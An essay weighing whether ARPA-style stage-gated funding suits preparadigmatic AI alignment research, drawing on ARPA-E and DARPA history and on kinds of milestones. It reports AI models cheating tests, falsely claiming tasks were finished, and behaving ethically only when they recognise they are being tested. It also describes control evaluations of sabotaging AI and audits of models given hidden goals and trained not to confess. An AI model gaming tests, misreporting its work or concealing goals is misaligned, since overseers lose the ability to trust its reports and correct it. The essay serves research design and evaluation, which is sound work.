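# Whether stage-gated milestone funding suits preparadigmatic alignment research

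## Stage gates, the ARPA model and what a preparadigmatic field lacks

Stage-gated funding pays for research in phases. The funder and researchers agree at the outset on results the project should reach by certain dates, and the funder releases the money for each phase only after reviewing the previous one. The method is common at agencies modelled on the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the United States Department of Defense founded in 1958. Since 2024, funders have also tried it on AI alignment, the research that aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), for example, used it in its Safeguarded AI programme. However, many alignment researchers describe their field as preparadigmatic, meaning that its members do not yet share problems, methods and standards of success. Reviewers at each gate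 need some standard to judge by, so it is not obvious that stage-gated funding suits the field.

### How a stage-gated award works

In 2010, ARPA-E, the American energy department's version of ARPA, opened a programme on batteries for the electricity grid and required applicants to project a storage cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018). *Funding Breakthrough Research*, the same paper, describes a typical ARPA-E programme as $30 million split equally among ten teams over about three years.

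Suppose the programme manager (called a "programme director" at ARPA-E and ARIA) splits each award into three one-year phases of $1 million each. By the end of the first year, a team must show a laboratory cell that keeps 80 per cent of its capacity after 500 charges. This is a milestone, a result agreed in advance, with a date, that the manager uses to review the project. The second milestone might be a working module and the third a prototype that meets the cost target. The teams report on progress every quarter. Each year ends with a gate, where the manager makes a go/no-go decision to continue, change or stop the project.

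If six of the ten teams pass the first gate and three pass the second, the programme spends $10 million, then $6 million, then $3 million, for a total of $19 million instead of $30 million. The manager can put the remaining $11 million into the three survivors or into new teams. The manager doesn't need to know at the start which battery chemistry will win, because the first $10 million pays for information about where to spend the rest, as well as for research.

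In practice, ARPA-E's managers often rewrite milestones, budgets and timetables during a project. Azoulay and colleagues found that they expand budgets and schedules more often than they cut them, although a project that misses a major milestone is far more likely to end early. The gate in the battery example is still workable for two reasons. Anyone with the right instrument can check whether the cell kept its capacity, and a cell that fails after fifty charges is a problem for any grid battery, whatever theory its designers favour.

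The term "stage-gate" comes from business. Robert Cooper, a business-school professor, first used it in print in 1988 and presented the method to managers as a new tool in *Stage-gate systems* (1990). He treats it as the successor to a 1960s process based on NASA's. In his later account, *The Stage-Gate Model*, a new product passes through stages of work from concept to launch, and senior managers meet at a gate before each stage. The project team brings deliverables specified beforehand. The managers judge them against set criteria and choose among "Go, Kill, Hold, or Recycle". If they choose "Go", they also set the budget, the staff, the next deliverables and the date of the next gate. Cooper compares the process to stud poker, where the bets grow as the players see more cards.

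Cooper cites surveys in which 88 per cent of American firms that develop new products, and about 54 per cent of firms worldwide, used stage-gate or something similar. He also holds the trademark in Canada and Europe, and many of the benefits he lists were reported by the companies themselves. The figures show that the method is popular in product development, but they are of rather limited use to a research funder, because Cooper's gatekeepers can compare projects by the money each product might earn. He warns that even these financial data are often uncertain or biased, and adds a scoring model to compensate. In the article that mentions NASA, Cooper also complained that existing systems were too slow and bureaucratic, and proposed "fuzzy gates", whose decisions would depend on the situation and could carry conditions.

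### The ARPA model

Gates are only one part of how an ARPA-style agency works. Azoulay and colleagues, who had all taken part in the National Academies' assessment of ARPA-E, reduce the model to four elements:

- **Flexible organisation.** The agency answers to the top of its department, has few layers of management, hires outside civil-service rules and keeps its programme managers for only three to five years.
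- **Programme design by the manager.** A newcomer to ARPA-E may spend up to eighteen months of a three-year contract talking to researchers and companies, looking for a gap that a focused investment could fill, before pitching a programme to the agency's leaders.
- **Discretion in selection.** Managers may read peer reviews but need not follow them. About half the projects that ARPA-E chose between 2009 and 2015 had scores too low to win funding on a simple ranking.
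- **Active management.** After the award the manager keeps a say over tasks, budgets, milestones and technical goals, where most public funders leave researchers to run their own projects.

In the ARPA model, milestones and go/no-go reviews are part of active management only. A manager could design a programme and pick its teams without setting any gates, and ARPA, now called DARPA, has at times leaned that way. In the 1960s and 1990s it relied on broad calls for proposals and on choosing the right people. George Heilmeier, director from 1975 to 1977, and Tony Tether, director from 2001 to 2008, emphasised milestones and go/no-go reviews. Researchers had to report every quarter in all these periods.

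So a field might suit the ARPA model and still not suit gates. But Azoulay and colleagues, who would also confine the model to missions with quantifiable goals, suspect that its elements work best together. A manager who backs controversial projects on personal judgement takes on extra risk, and stopping the weak ones early limits that risk. This is plausible, but they proposed it as an idea that still needed research. DARPA's history also counts somewhat against it, since the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, dates from the 1960s, when the agency was run more loosely.

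### Science before its first paradigm

The word "preparadigmatic" goes back to the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. A paradigm, in the narrower of his two main senses, is a concrete achievement that a scientific community takes as its model, such as Newton's *Opticks*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, such a model suggests new puzzles and ways of attacking them, and supplies the standard for judging proposed solutions. A milestone relies on this last function.

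Before Newton, students of light had no such model. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn describes one school that took light to be particles coming off bodies, another that took it to be a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and a third that brought in an emanation from the eye. Each writer rebuilt the subject from its foundations and was fairly free to choose the observations that suited him. Kuhn accepts that these men were scientists and made discoveries, but he says they addressed their books to rival schools as much as to nature. Their debates over legitimate methods, problems and standards of solution served "rather to define schools than to produce agreement".

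His other main case, electricity in the early eighteenth century, shows what this could mean for a funder. One group of experimenters regarded attraction and friction as the fundamental phenomena and put off studying conduction, recently discovered by Stephen Gray. Another group thought of electricity as a fluid that could run through conductors, and several of its members had the idea of bottling it. Their efforts produced the Leyden jar in the early 1740s, and Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining the jar did much to make his theory the field's first paradigm. If a patron in 1735 had asked the first group to write the milestones, they would probably have seen work on conduction as a distraction.

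However, Kuhn also thinks that someone exploring nature casually or at random might never have found the Leyden jar. The fluid theorists found it because they held a definite belief, rejected by other schools, that guided what they tried next. In a postscript to the second edition, he accordingly granted that schools in an immature science have paradigms too, though not yet the sort that makes steady puzzle-solving possible. People in such a field can therefore set themselves targets, but not ones that rival schools would accept as a measure of progress.

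### Why researchers call alignment preparadigmatic

Alignment researchers use Kuhn's word "preparadigmatic" in a slightly different sense. In the LessWrong comments on Lee Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), one reply explains it as the lack of any satisfactory paradigm for "the parts of the field-to-be that really matter", and the same thread also applies the term to the alignment of artificial general intelligence. Kuhn meant that researchers had not agreed on a paradigm, whereas these writers mean that there is no good one to agree on. This matters to a funder because researchers could agree on a poor standard, and the stage gates would then run smoothly while sending money to the wrong work.

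The field also lacks agreement, starting with what alignment is. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three ideals in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. Under "task reliability", a system is aligned if it does what people want it to do. "Social judiciousness" concerns whether a system creates or worsens harmful trends in society in the setting where people use it. "Takeover avoidance" concerns future systems that might pursue their own goals against human interests, and hide those goals until nobody could interfere.

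These ideals can conflict. Training a language model to invent fewer facts makes it more reliable and may reduce misinformation, but a researcher worried about AI takeover may object that it makes the system more competent without making its aims safer. Some alignment researchers would therefore see a milestone such as "halve the rate of invented facts" as progress, while others would see it as a step back. Jha and colleagues reach their conclusion by conceptual analysis and do not measure how often such conflicts arise. They accept that some projects, such as filtering dangerous or biased material out of training data, could serve more than one ideal with little harm to the others.

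*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a thematic analysis of 172 papers, also found inconsistent definitions and some papers with none, which makes it hard to assess the state of the field. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026) added that "misalignment" has two meanings, a departure from a specified target and a harmful outcome. It recommends fixing the target beforehand, which a milestone does, but someone still has to choose the target.

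Researchers also do not agree on how they would recognise a solution. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) distinguishes between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria and answers that experts reliably agree on, while fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may differ. People working to make AI more capable get mostly crisp feedback, because they can train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers most need to know whether a powerful system will take a misaligned action once it is in use, but nobody can safely test this. They instead measure proxies, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the network, or experiments on weaker and safer models, and then have to judge what the results imply.

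Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think that human judgement is systematically flawed on many hard-to-supervise tasks. One task they class as hard to supervise is steering a body of research, which includes assessing whether a direction is worth pursuing and so comes close to a go/no-go decision. However, their subject is the automation of alignment research by AI agents, and their main evidence about human judgement is historical, such as physicists' long belief in a luminiferous aether. That evidence is a reason to distrust a confident reviewer at a gate, but it doesn't show that reviewers judge worse than the researchers they review.

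The field lacks a test partly because, as Jha and colleagues wrote in 2026, researchers concerned with takeover still had no generally superhuman systems to align. These researchers instead study the apparent goals and preferences of present models and hope the findings carry over. The battery team is better placed because its small cell and full-size prototype share a chemistry.

### Whether the label still fits

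Alignment researchers do measure things. Bowkis and colleagues quote figures showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and in 29 per cent of samples OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. A team could promise to halve either rate by a given date, and a programme manager could check the result. Some lines of work also have their own metrics. In weak-to-strong generalisation, where a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one, researchers report the share of the performance gap between the two models that the training recovers.

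The most explicit dispute over the label "preparadigmatic" concerns mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a neural network. Sharkey argues that the field was never preparadigmatic, because it took nearly all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience. Researchers switch off parts of a network to see what changes, much as neuroscientists disable parts of a brain. They look for the inputs that most excite a given neuron, as Hubel and Wiesel did in 1959. In both fields, showing that a neuron takes part in some interesting representation counts as a contribution.

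Tan had already taken the opposite view in *mech interp lacks good paradigms* (2024), using a thought experiment from neuroscience. Engineers understand a microprocessor at every level, but neuroscience techniques applied to one fail to reveal how it is built. The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, because Sharkey concedes that computational neuroscience has not made a huge amount of progress and that interpretability could well count as preparadigmatic if viewed as a branch of machine learning. When a commenter asked what difference it should make to researchers whether the field is preparadigmatic, Sharkey was not sure it made much.

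Sharkey's history of interpretability research matters to funders because it shows that a field with a paradigm can still change its standards within a three-year award. Until about 2021, researchers could make a contribution by showing that a network contained interpretable structure. From 2022 the field turned to superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, and then to sparse dictionary learning, a technique for separating those features. By 2025 Sharkey saw a crisis, because nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature and attempts to use the technique in practice had given mixed results. A team that promised in 2022 to deliver a larger and cleaner dictionary of features by 2025 might have met every milestone on time and still found its colleagues doubting whether they wanted one.

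It therefore seems wrong to call alignment as a whole preparadigmatic, or to drop the label altogether. The Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million backed by the UK's AI Security Institute and others, sets out its priorities as separate questions for separate disciplines, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. Specialists may well agree on whether a proof holds or an experiment replicates. The label fits much better when applied to the step from such results to the conclusion that a powerful future system is safe. Jha and colleagues ask researchers to keep their results separate from that conclusion by naming the proxy they work on. A milestone could also name the proxy, though the manager would still have to decide how much weight to give it.

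Some argue that the ARPA model works only where a funder can measure progress towards the goal, which would rule it out for much of alignment research. Others argue that programme managers can adapt the model to a field without settled metrics by changing what the milestones require and what happens when a team misses one.

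## Whether an ARPA programme needs a measurable goal

The clearest source for the restrictive view is the paper in which Azoulay and colleagues reduced the ARPA model to four elements. They give three conditions for a research area to be "ARPA-ble". The area needs a mission, meaning a practical outcome that somebody wants. Its technology should be young, and some obstacle, such as the cost of a full-scale demonstration, should be keeping private firms from bringing new technology to market. Alignment research seems to meet at least the first two conditions. However, they add that the mission must come with "quantifiable goals and sub-goals with trackable progress metrics".

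They think the BRAIN Initiative of the US National Institutes of Health, which aims to revolutionise our understanding of the human brain, may not suit an ARPA-style agency, because nobody can practically measure how well scientists understand the brain. They also rule out agencies that fund basic research, because sub-goals there are often hard to define. By the same reasoning, programmes to understand what a neural network is computing, or to find out whether a powerful AI system will pursue goals of its own, would be a poor fit.

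### The argument in steps

Azoulay and colleagues state the requirement in a single paragraph and do not argue for it at length. The rest of their paper suggests how the argument would go:

1. An ARPA-style agency can afford to back controversial projects only if its managers redirect or end the weak ones along the way.
2. To do that, the manager has to know, while a project is still running, whether it is getting closer to the goal.
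3. The manager finds out by checking the project against benchmarks, which come from a numerical target for the whole programme.
4. A mission that nobody can measure yields no such target, so the manager cannot tell which projects to end and the agency bears the full risk.

The battery programme described earlier, GRIDS, shows these steps working. It put $27.7 million into 12 projects, according to ARPA-E's *GRIDS Grid-Scale Renewable Energy Storage Program* (2012). Grid storage then relied on pumping water uphill, which is possible in only a handful of places, and ARPA-E wanted storage cheap enough to use anywhere with wind and solar power. The target of $100 per kilowatt-hour gives every team a budget. A project whose electrolyte alone costs $120 per kilowatt-hour is off course, however elegant its chemistry. Azoulay and colleagues add that the industry later adopted the figure as its own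 benchmark.

The target also meant that ARPA-E did not have to choose a technology. A later storage programme, DAYS, was open to thermal, mechanical, chemical and electrochemical systems. ARPA-E therefore kept its targets mainly economic, such as 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for each cycle of storage, and asked applicants for the technical detail that reviewers would need. Engineers who favoured different technologies could still compete on cost. A field with unsettled methods can therefore suit stage gates, provided its members agree on what they are trying to achieve, but alignment researchers disagree about their goals as well as their methods.

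The third step is the weakest. A manager can learn how a project is going by reading its results or asking its rivals, and neither requires a number. The BRAIN example is also less decisive than it looks. DARPA's own mission is to make pivotal investments in breakthrough technologies, and Azoulay and colleagues admit that the usual measures of innovation do not suit such goals. Their requirement must therefore apply to individual programmes, such as GRIDS, which had a numerical target. But a manager could also design a measurable programme within the BRAIN Initiative, for example to record from ten times as many neurons at once. If that is enough, almost any mission qualifies. Otherwise, the requirement must be that meeting the programme's targets brings the mission closer, which is much harder to establish for alignment than for batteries.

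### Measuring a technology at its start

The same paper offers some support for the view that the model can be adapted. Azoulay and colleagues say the ARPA model works best at the start of a technology's "S-curve", a plot of performance against research effort. Performance rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off as the technology approaches its limits.

When progress follows an S-curve, an early gate can end a project that is on course. Let performance equal 1/(1 + e^(5 − E)), where E is the effort spent so far, from 0 to 10 units, and 1 is the technology's limit. Performance is about 0.05 after two units of effort, 0.5 after five and about 0.95 after eight. A manager who held a gate after two units and expected a fifth of the final performance for a fifth of the effort would end this project, even though it was exactly on course. A second technology that will never get beyond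 0.1 might also score 0.05 at that gate, so the manager would have to judge which of the two will improve sharply without help from the metric.

So ARPA-style managers already work where early measurements are poor, and a rigid numerical gate could do harm even in a field like batteries. But this argument applies only partly to alignment, because an S-curve plots progress on some measure, and alignment researchers have not agreed on one. Engineers can measure a battery's cost and capacity from the first day, even when the results are disappointing.

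A field might also get its measures because a funder insists on them. When the US Congress was considering an ARPA for health, Sampat and Cook-Deegan (2021) wrote that the new agency would have to decide what is "ARPA-able" in medicine. They suggested this might force biomedical researchers to do something they had historically avoided: define the health outcomes they want, rank them, work backwards to the research needed and measure progress. On this view, the ARPA model partly creates measurable goals, so a funder need not wait for them. Medicine had an advantage, however, because people already knew how to count deaths and years of illness, and the hard part was agreeing on which diseases came first. Pressure from a funder could make alignment researchers say more plainly which outcome they are working towards, but it is less likely to produce a test that they do not know how to build.

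### DARPA with and without gates

DARPA's history offers a more direct test, because the agency changed its policy on gates several times while keeping the other parts of the ARPA model. Jack Ruina, who became director in 1961, valued scientific merit above immediate military use and left programme managers largely to themselves. By 1974 the agency's director, Lukasik, did not consider anything a proposal unless it had milestones. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist, ran the agency's computing office from 1962 to 1964 and again from 1974. According to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, he recalled a proposal from Stanford that was full of good ideas but had to be completely restructured to include milestones.

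George Heilmeier, who took over in 1975, went further. Every proposal now had to answer six questions:

- What are the limits of current practice?
- What is the current state of the technology?
- What is new about these ideas?
- What would be the measure of success?
- What are the milestones and the "mid-term exams"?
- How will I know you are making progress?

Half of Heilmeier's principles are about measurement. Gilliam (2025), in *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA*, points out that none of them was new to the agency, but Heilmeier enforced them much more strictly. Licklider thought that Heilmeier, a device physicist, wanted to understand AI in the way he understood liquid crystal displays, and that nobody could do so at the time. Heilmeier ended the agency's speech-recognition programme even though it had met its milestones. His successor, Robert Fossum, relaxed the regime. Fossum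 recruited Robert Kahn to run the computing office and agreed to Kahn's condition that basic computing research get more money.

The same shift happened again a generation later. Fuchs's *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* (2010) draws on about fifty interviews with managers, academics and companies to study DARPA's microelectronics office before and after Tony Tether became the agency's director in 2001. In the 1990s researchers had much freedom. Under Tether they had to deliver specified technical results, typically within six to nine months, and then pass a go/no-go review. One programme, on using light to carry data within a chip, gave teams nine months to build and demonstrate the devices and then two years to design networks connecting them. Teams also had to propose interim milestones every six months, with quantitative performance measures.

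Yet the programme managers worked in much the same way in both periods. They asked researchers what was becoming possible, funded several groups on a common theme, and made the groups present their results to one another. Fuchs concludes that these habits lasted while the rules around them changed. This is fairly good evidence that a manager can run an ARPA-style programme without formal gates. It does not show whether gates help, because the recipients of the money changed at the same time as the reviews. Tether also classified more of the research and often required universities and start-ups to join teams led by established companies.

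In one story from the 1990s, a DARPA manager made funding decisions without a formal gate. A researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, brought him a two-point plot of how an electronic property of silicon-germanium varied with the share of germanium. The manager replied that "two dots don't make a program" and asked for a third. The researcher faxed it the next day and received a small grant, and the manager gave IBM about $2 million to work on the same effect. Nobody had set a milestone, but both men knew what a third point would show, because semiconductor physics already had its measures. DARPA's experience in microelectronics therefore shows that the ARPA model can work without gates, but not that it can work without measurement.

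### A programme without numerical targets

Computing in the early 1960s was closer to alignment today. *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) lists basic research to increase understanding of pattern perception, problem solving and learning among the research areas of ARPA's computing office. An ARPA office therefore had a goal that was no easier to measure than the BRAIN Initiative's.

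The office's best-known early project was Project MAC, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1963 and had received $25 million by 1970. It centred on time-sharing, in which a large computer switches between users so quickly that each seems to have the whole machine. Besides a faster computer, Licklider wanted something close to "an advance in the way of thinking about computing", as quoted in the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

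In *J. C. R. Licklider Interview*, Aspray and Norberg (1988) asked Licklider what conditions he had set. He mentioned an excellent proposal, themes such as interactive computing and time-sharing, good people, and a summer study to bring in researchers from across the industry. MIT had a lot of freedom over which projects to pursue. He did not mention targets for the number of users, speed or cost. His office did make some use of milestones. He said he had practically written some other proposals himself because he could not persuade the researchers that they needed milestones. His advice was not to ask why, which suggests that he saw them mainly as a formality.

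The project did well. In 1964 MIT had 24 terminals connected to its existing time-sharing system, and the project's second system, Multics, eventually supported 1,000. By the mid-1970s almost every mainframe sold offered time-sharing. The National Research Council attributes the agency's success in computing to a "light touch", with little paperwork and managers who knew the field well. The project might have failed a funding gate in 1969, when Bell Laboratories, one of MIT's partners, withdrew because a commercial product was still many years away. Some of Bell's researchers, frustrated by the complexity of Multics, went on to write Unix, a simpler and much more successful operating system.

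This example is limited evidence. People still discuss Project MAC because it succeeded, and no comparable record exists of the block grants that failed. It also built on a time-sharing system that MIT already had running in 1961. Licklider admitted that he had looked for work already under way because he planned to stay only a year and needed something to demonstrate. Most importantly for alignment, it was easy to see whether time-sharing worked. Users would notice whether thirty people could use the computer at once, so Licklider could leave out a numerical target. Success in alignment may be harder to see, because an AI system that concealed its goals might please its users just as much as an aligned one.

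### Splitting alignment into parts

A common reply to the restrictive view is that no programme has to take on alignment as a whole. ARPA-style programmes could fund the parts with measurable goals and leave the rest to other funders.

One way to divide the alignment problem is into two parts. The first is to build an algorithm that is extremely good at optimisation. Given a mathematical function that scores every possible text between 0 and 1, the algorithm has to find a text that scores at least as well as anything a person or organisation could produce. The second is to write down human values as such a function. If both succeeded, people could ask the algorithm for a plan that scored highly on their own values.

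The first part, building an algorithm that can optimise any function, would suit a programme manager well because progress can be measured. Teams could run their algorithms on a hundred test functions and compare the scores with those of human experts, and the manager could set a milestone of beating the experts on sixty of them by the end of the first year. For the second part, a manager could check that a proposed function was mathematically well defined, but not whether it captured what people value. The first part is also dangerous on its own, because such an algorithm will optimise a bad function too, so a programme could meet every milestone and leave the world less safe.

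How much is lost by funding only the measurable part depends on how the parts combine. If both must succeed, even large progress on the measurable part can add little to the chance of overall success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the measurable part has a 50 per cent chance of success and the other part has an independent 10 per cent chance. The chance of overall success is then 5 per cent. A gated programme that raises the measurable part's chance to 90 per cent raises the overall chance to only 9 per cent, while raising the other part's chance to 50 per cent instead would raise the overall chance to 25 per cent. The gated programme would compare better if either part were valuable alone.

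The measurable part can still be worth funding. In the early 1980s Kahn believed that computers had to become about a thousand times more powerful before they could approach AI applications. According to Gilliam, Kahn pursued this by backing better chips, new kinds of software and machines that ran many processors in parallel. He could not measure progress towards intelligence, but he could measure computing power, and he had a reason to think that AI depended on it. A funder of alignment research would need a similar reason for each part it chose to measure, or it would risk supporting only what is easy to measure.

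Whether splitting the problem does harm also depends on who funds the unmeasurable part. Azoulay and colleagues regard ARPA-style agencies as one kind of funder among several, including others that let researchers choose their own questions and work with little oversight. If such funders support the unmeasurable part, a gated programme on the measurable part takes nothing away from it. Splitting makes things worse if the gated programme attracts money and researchers that would otherwise have gone to the unmeasurable part.

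Engineers also divide a battery into parts, but the cost per kilowatt-hour covers the whole device, so a manager can use it to decide whether a cheaper electrolyte is worth a shorter lifespan. Dividing alignment into parts gives the manager of each part something to measure, but no agreed figure shows whether gains on one part make up for losses on another. Somebody still has to judge how to divide the problem and how much to spend on each part.

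### Whether the model survives without its gates

Azoulay and colleagues suspect that the elements of the ARPA model work best together, so even if a funder can leave the gates out, the rest of the model may work less well without them. Economists call practices complementary when adopting one raises the return from adopting another.

A little notation makes the claim more precise. Let F(d, g) be the value of the research an agency produces, with d = 1 if managers choose projects at their own discretion and 0 if they follow reviewers' scores, and with g = 1 if there are gates and 0 if there are none. Discretion and gates are complements if

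F(1, 1) − F(1, 0) > F(0, 1) − F(0, 0).

The inequality means that gates add more value when managers have discretion than when they do not. This may well be true of batteries, but it does not imply that an agency with discretion and no gates, F(1, 0), would do worse than a conventional funder, F(0, 0). Nor does it imply that gates help at all. With bad enough measures, gates could reduce the value of the research in both kinds of agency, and discretion and gates would still be complements if gates did less damage where managers had discretion.

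A manager can also manage actively without go/no-go reviews, for example by visiting laboratories and introducing researchers to each other. In the 1990s DARPA's managers required the groups they funded to meet in workshops, and one manager recalled that researchers would see what others were doing and reset their own goals. Such meetings give a project some discipline without a milestone. They probably work best when the groups are impressed by the same results, but rival schools in a preparadigmatic field often disagree about which results are impressive.

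There is some evidence that gates matter more when managers know less about the people they fund. A 1984 law restricted contact between DARPA's managers and potential contractors, who now had to compete formally. Ronald Ohlander, who ran a computer-vision programme for a self-driving army vehicle, could no longer agree informally with researchers on who would do what, and he had never worked with some of the companies that might win. Gilliam reports that dividing the programme into two phases let DARPA drop weak contractors after two years, and that it had to dismiss the vehicle's prime contractor, Martin Marietta, at the end of the first phase. Licklider had needed gates less because he dealt largely with people he already knew and trusted, but researchers at universities outside his favoured centres complained that he had unfairly overlooked them.

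An alignment funder could probably remove the gates and keep the rest of the model, provided it found managers who knew the researchers and their work closely. Such managers would usually come from within the field and bring one school's view of what counts as progress. They can offset this by funding rivals side by side. One DARPA manager whom Fuchs interviewed did so deliberately, funding IBM and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to work on competing versions of the same chip technology, and both succeeded. An alignment manager would have to be willing to fund a rival school even if they found its results unconvincing.

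## How to write a milestone without an agreed metric

A project with gates needs milestones that somebody can check, whichever schools of alignment research a programme manager funds. These milestones have to rely on proxies, and the hard part is choosing good ones.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team faced this problem in 2025, when it gave up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Under the approach described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, researchers first pick a "North Star", a stepping-stone goal such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. They then pick a "proxy task", an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. The team considers a proxy task good if success on it would change the researchers' minds about how much progress they had made.

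A manager can put this test into numbers. Suppose a line of research has a 30 per cent chance of leading somewhere, and would pass the milestone 80 per cent of the time if it did. If research that leads nowhere passes 40 per cent of the time, a pass raises the manager's estimate to only 46 per cent:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.46

If research that leads nowhere passes only 10 per cent of the time, a pass raises the estimated chance of success to 77 per cent. A useful milestone is therefore one that hopeless projects are more likely to fail than promising ones.

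A manager can choose from at least five kinds of milestone: a benchmark score, survival of an independent attack, recovery of a fact that an examiner planted, an experiment with agreed consequences, and a theoretical result judged by referees.

### Reaching a score on a benchmark

A benchmark milestone is the easiest to write because the manager only has to name a set of tests and a score. But a pass shows only that the method does well on those tests, not that they measure what people think they measure. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers used a "steering vector", an adjustment to the model's internal activity, to make it less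 aware of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. A team whose milestone was a rate below 1 per cent would have passed on the first result.

The required score can also be hard to justify. DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, the networks used for the sparse dictionary learning described earlier. It measured how accurately a small number of features could reproduce a network's activity and found designs that reduced the error. But the team did not know how to interpret the improvement, because zero error, though ideal, seemed unrealistic and nobody knew how much error was acceptable. A manager who had asked for a 20 per cent reduction could not have explained why 10 per cent was too little.

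A threshold is easier to justify when it is set against a baseline, the result expected without the funded work. DeepMind's researchers recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning. A milestone could require a new method to beat these. Sparse autoencoders would have failed that test on Sonnet 4.5, where they did no better than a steering vector made from one pair of contrasting prompts.

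In a study of AI agents that do alignment research, Anthropic reported how much "safety headroom" each method closed, meaning the share of the gap between a baseline score and a perfect one. If the baseline is 60 per cent and a method scores 80 per cent, the method closes half the gap. Anthropic also tested the best method for reducing deception on a separate behavioural audit and on a model 4.5 times larger. A manager could write such checks into the milestone, because a team that has only tuned its method to one benchmark will probably fail them. How much of the gap a team must close is still arbitrary.

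### Surviving an independent attack

A manager can also replace the fixed tests with an adversary that tries to defeat the method. *TAIS RFP* (2025), an applicant guide from the American funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), does this for several research areas, including unlearning, which aims to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. To be eligible, applicants had to judge their method by whether an adversary with full access to the model's weights could recover the knowledge. The guide reports that existing methods fail this test completely. They might well have passed a benchmark of virology questions, since a model can stop answering such questions while retaining the knowledge.

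The guide also calls for "control evaluations", which test whether people could safely use an AI system that was trying to sabotage them. A blue team builds safeguards around the AI and has it do valuable work. A red team writes the AI's attack plan and wins if the AI achieves a harmful side goal before the blue team shuts it down.

Attacks are attractive in a preparadigmatic field because others can repeat a successful one, which makes it good evidence whatever school the attacker belongs to. A manager who funds rival schools can ask each to attack the other's work without either having to accept the other's theory. Open Philanthropy allows the same people to be both the red team and the blue team. That is reasonable for research but would be a mistake at a gate, where the blue team's next grant depends on the red team failing.

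Survival is weaker evidence, because it shows only that these attackers, with this much time and access, did not find a way in. If attackers make 300 independent attempts of the same kind and all fail, we can be 95 per cent confident that such attempts succeed less than about 1 per cent of the time (the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of attempts). That estimate does not cover a cleverer attack that nobody tried. A milestone can require zero successful attacks, which looks less arbitrary than a benchmark score, but someone still has to choose how long the attackers get and how much to pay them.

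The milestone also has to define a successful attack. In its call for research on misbehaviour, Open Philanthropy wanted cases where a model competently pursues a forbidden goal. It excluded mistakes and misunderstandings, which it expected to become rarer as models improved, but admitted that the two can't always be clearly separated. If the teams don't define success before the attack, they will probably argue about it at the gate.

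### Recovering a planted fact

Open Philanthropy compares some alignment research to a medical "challenge trial", in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment. Researchers train a model to misbehave and then see whether their methods catch it. A milestone can similarly require a team to find a fact that an examiner has planted in a model, without being told what it is. The examiner knows the right answer, which is rare in alignment research.

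Anthropic's 2025 study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues, is the best-known example. Researchers gave a model a hidden goal through additional training, and others who did not know the goal tried to uncover it. DeepMind's team uses the study to answer the complaint that proxy tasks are too narrow, since finding the goal tests whether people understand what is going on inside a model.

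Testing a method on a single model cannot show how often it works. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models for *AuditBench*, with 14 hidden behaviours among them, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on either conversations that displayed it or documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, because many otherwise admitted the behaviour when asked.

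The investigator was an AI agent, run 16 times on each model with each set of tools. It questioned the model and made ten guesses, and another AI judged whether any was right. With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a second AI to write many varied openings, which the model continued as plain text. Tools that examined the network's internals did worse than the best tools that used only its outputs, and one of these internal tools, which steered the model towards honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

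These figures give a manager a baseline and a realistic idea of what a good tool adds. However, the results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. On models trained with documents, the best tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs. On models trained with conversations, its advantage was modest, and with the stronger training against confession it largely disappeared. An examiner could therefore make the same 60 per cent threshold easy or nearly impossible to meet by choosing how the models are trained.

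An average can also hide what a tool is good for. One tool gave the agent summaries of conversations from an automated audit. With it, the agent did slightly worse overall than with chat alone, at 30.9 per cent, but found the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. It found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. A manager who looked only at the average would have dropped a tool that complemented the others.

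Most importantly, success with planted behaviours doesn't show that a method would find an objective that arose by itself. The investigator also knew there was something to find. In a real audit, the model may have no hidden objective, so a milestone should include some ordinary models and count false alarms. Allowing ten guesses per model would make little sense in that kind of test.

### Agreeing in advance what an experiment will decide

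When a manager mainly needs to know whether an idea deserves more money, the milestone can require the team to run a particular experiment by a certain date. The contract can specify which results will lead to more funding and which will end it. The team passes the milestone by running the experiment properly, even if the idea fails. This gives researchers less reason to hide bad news, although they may still lose funding for the next phase.

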